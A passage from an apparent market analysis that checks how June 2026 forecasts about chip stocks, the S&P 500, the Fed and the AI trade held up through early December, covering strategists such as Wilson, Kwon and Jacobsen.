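| A crack in the AI trade | Chip shares would keep falling | Unclear: chip index up less than 1% by June 10 | Mostly wrong: up 3%, but 14% below its June record | Right about direction: down 23% |
| A healthy pause | The S&P 500 would reach 8,000 by year-end | Promising: up 2.3% by June 15 | Mostly right: up 5.9%, at a record | Doubtful: down 1.2% |
| Positioning | The chip bull market would continue | Unclear | Doubtful: no new record since June 22 | Wrong: 36% below the record |
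| A rate scare | The Fed would raise rates and shares would suffer | Unclear | Right about the Fed, wrong about shares | Right about the Fed, partly right about shares |

Dick's claim looked right for several days. Chip shares had fallen in three of the four sessions to June 10, and on June 11 Invezz's *Wall Street's AI-fueled surge is running into resistance* (2026) reported that investors had used the rebounds to sell. Less than two weeks later the chip index was at a record, and anyone who had blindly bought on June 5 had gained almost 20%. Buying the dip did not end on June 5, but it became unreliable. It failed in July, had worked by the time the broad indexes set records in September and October, and failed again in October.

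The SpaceX sale tested the second part of Jacobsen's argument. The company raised $75 billion, investors reportedly ordered $250 billion of shares, and the stock rose 19% on its first day, according to The Brigade's *24.26 Weekly TrendDown* (2026). Chip stocks still reached a record ten days later, so the new shares did not drain money from them for long. One possible reason is that investors whose orders SpaceX could not fill still had their cash. But investors often order more shares than they want, so the $250 billion overstates the cash they had available.

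Larkin's forecast was the most modest of the June predictions and held up best over the following weeks. The rally resumed but was easily disturbed, as the unexplained plunge on June 9 and the rout of June 23 showed. By then Axios' *Tech stock slump could be a reality-check moment* (2026) was describing investors as jittery about how far chip shares had risen, although demand for AI was still growing.

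Kwon was right that June 5 wasn't the end of the chip bull market, since the index set a record 17 days later. But by the end of July it had fallen at least 20% from that record, which is the usual definition of a bear market. An investor who held chip shares because of what he said had lost 23% by December 4.

In early October, Wilson's reading looked the best. The S&P 500 had covered about 70% of the distance from its June 5 close to 8,000, with almost three months left. Huang's advice had also worked, since Nvidia was worth roughly a fifth more. By the end of November, however, Nvidia's shares were about a quarter below their June 5 price. Huang had been right about demand, which was still very high, but wrong about its effect on the share price. Knowing Nvidia's order book gave him no special knowledge of what investors would pay for its profits, or of a scandal still to come.

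Torres was right that a rate rise had become more likely, and the Fed delivered one in September. Fundstrat was wrong about the Fed, but for four months its advice would have served shareholders better. The S&P 500 set its October record three weeks after the rate rise, with the ten-year Treasury yield above 5%. Higher rates became a more convincing explanation later in October, when investors worried that rates would limit spending on data centers. Even then, rates did not move shares consistently. Chip stocks plunged on November 20 and December 4 while Treasury yields were falling.

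### How Kwon changed his mind

Kwon's view changed more than anyone else's. In mid-June his team still expected the market to rise. Investor sentiment had returned to neutral, which left "room for upside in the AI trade". The team also raised its forecast of S&P 500 companies' 2026 profits from $315 to $340 a share. It saw inflation as the main danger, but only if it led the Fed to act.

By early September the Fed was preparing to react. Kwon's team now advised "broad cautiousness", citing over-investment in AI and the risk of more moratoriums on data centers before the midterm elections, according to Bloomberg's *Wells Fargo, JPMorgan turn cautious on US stocks* (2026). On September 15, the first day of the meeting at which the Fed raised rates, the bank cut its S&P 500 target from 7,950 to 7,700, The Yeshiva World's *WALL STREET WARNING* reported. The bank also lowered its rating on technology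 shares to neutral and warned that the market could fall 5% to 10% in the short term, according to 东方财富网's *风暴即将来袭？* (2026), a Chinese account of the note.

Kwon's team cut its target while raising its profit forecasts, because it expected investors to pay much less for each dollar of profit. In June it expected companies to earn $390 a share in 2027 and set a target of 7,950, or 20.4 times that profit. In September it expected $425 a share and set a target of 7,700, or 18.1 times.

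He gave several reasons. Investors had 72% of their money in shares, the highest proportion since 1969. His team estimated that about 60% was reasonable with Treasury yields above 5%. The team also forecast that profits in 2027 would be 42% above their long-term trend, the largest gap since the 1950s, and expected them to come under pressure in 2028 if AI spending slowed.

Kwon's September warning was early but roughly right. The S&P 500 rose to a record on October 6 and then fell almost 12% by November 20. By mid-November he thought share prices already reflected many of the dangers, including the enormous revenue growth that AI spending required and borrowing comparable to that of the 1990s telecommunications boom. He set a target of 8,200 for the end of 2027, the lowest on Wall Street at the time, and stayed neutral on AI equipment suppliers' shares, according to 信報's *富國料標指明年底觸及8200點*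 (2026), a Hong Kong report.

Within five months, Kwon, the leading advocate of "positioning, not fundamentals", had come to worry about spending, debt and whether AI revenue would be large enough, concerns close to the doubts behind Jacobsen's warning. This doesn't prove that he misread June 5, because the reasons for one day's selling can differ from the outlook for the next two years. He also changed his advice when the Fed reacted, which was the condition he had named in June.

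### How Wilson kept his

Wilson was more consistent, partly because he kept extending the correction. On October 19 he said the three-month decline was nearly over but might last into November, according to EconoTimes' *Wilson Says Equity Weakness Could Extend Into November* (2026). On November 9 he said the correction had begun in June, and he expected it to end with the S&P 500 between 7,100 and 7,300. He blamed the Fed's tougher stance and a peak in the rate at which profit and revenue forecasts were improving, according to MarketWatch's *The market's correction is entering its final phase* (2026). Hackett had suggested something very similar about peak growth five months earlier.

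Wilson still expected the S&P 500 to reach 8,000 by the end of the year, a gain of 8.4% from the last close before his note, according to Inquisitr's *Morgan Stanley strategist Michael Wilson sees market slide nearing its end* (2026). That close, about 7,380, was within a few points of the June 5 close, so after five months the index had made almost no progress toward his target.

If the correction lasted from June to November, it included the S&P 500's record high in October. The index entered a correction, usually defined as a fall of at least 10% from a recent high, only on November 20. Wilson may have meant the many individual shares that had been falling for months, since he said in October that the losses were concentrated in parts of the market. But this makes his June reading hard to test, because rising prices would have confirmed that the reset was healthy, and falling prices meant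 only that it had not finished.

On November 18, Wilson told investors to buy if the S&P 500 returned to between 7,100 and 7,300, and he set a new twelve-month target of 8,700, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Morgan Stanley's Wilson Sets 8,700 S&P Target After One Last Dip* (2026). The index closed at 6,910 two days later, almost 3% below the bottom of his range. An investor who bought at 7,200 was down 4% at that close but slightly ahead by December 4.

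The fall made Wilson more bullish about the short term than he had been since April. He calculated that share prices now implied a 6% drop in corporate profits in 2027, while he expected a 14% rise, according to Hedgeweek's *Morgan Stanley's Wilson sees buying opportunity after US stock selloff*. Hedgeweek also reports that the S&P 500's price had fallen from almost 23 times expected profits in late October to about 16.5 times. This part of his evidence is weaker than it looks, because the two multiples probably use profits from different years. The index was only 12% below its peak, so profit forecasts would otherwise have had to rise by more than a fifth in a month.

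On November 30 Wilson said that the correction "that began in June is complete" (Ma, 2026, *Wall Street's correction is over*). He recommended some AI-related shares, including Broadcom. Four days later the chip index fell 6.4%. The S&P 500 needed to rise another 9.6% by the end of December to reach 8,000.

### Whether November proved the June warnings right

Part of November's losses came from the midterm elections, after which the S&P 500 fell 4.4% in a day, according to Inquisitr, and from Huang's departure from Nvidia. Analysts were not discussing either event on June 5, and neither was related to Broadcom's forecast or the May jobs report.

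But chip shares had been falling well before the elections. The chip index lost 2,782 points between June 5 and November 30, 55% of them by the end of October. The elections and the crisis at Nvidia can therefore account for less than half of the decline, even if they caused all of November's loss.

The financing of AI was a concern in both months. Schwab listed "mounting doubts" about it first among the reasons for the November 20 fall. According to Ma (2026), in *Stock market correction?*, UBS's wealth managers wrote that the risks around financing AI had increased and that the market was now more sensitive to disappointing profits. This supports Jacobsen's argument that AI companies' need for outside money was a warning, but offers little support for his claim that new shares would draw money away from existing ones.

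An investor who acted on Jacobsen's warning by selling chip shares at the June 5 close would have avoided a 23% loss by December but missed a 20% gain in the first 17 days. The warning took five months to come true, with a record high in between, so it identified a weakness but not when it would matter. Kwon's two warnings in September were more useful. In the first, about two months before the election, Kwon named data center moratoriums and over-investment as risks. In the second, on September 15, Kwon estimated how large the fall would be.

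By November it was also harder to separate the explanations that had competed in June, fear of higher interest rates and doubts about the AI trade, because investors were worried about both. Kevin Gordon of Schwab said investors were pricing in both a Fed that had to fight inflation and an economy that might slow if AI spending declined.

Most strategists responded to the November fall much as they had to the one in June. Viktor Shvets of Macquarie Capital said the panic "does not feel like an AI bust", and Gaurav Mallik of Modera Wealth Management called it a "garden variety correction". The day after the November 20 fall, Ma collected 2027 forecasts for the S&P 500 that ranged from 8,200 to 10,000, so even the lowest implied a gain of 19%. The strategists may be right, but those who expect large gains after almost any fall will nearly always call it healthy, so the reassurance of June 8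 is weak evidence about what happened on June 5.
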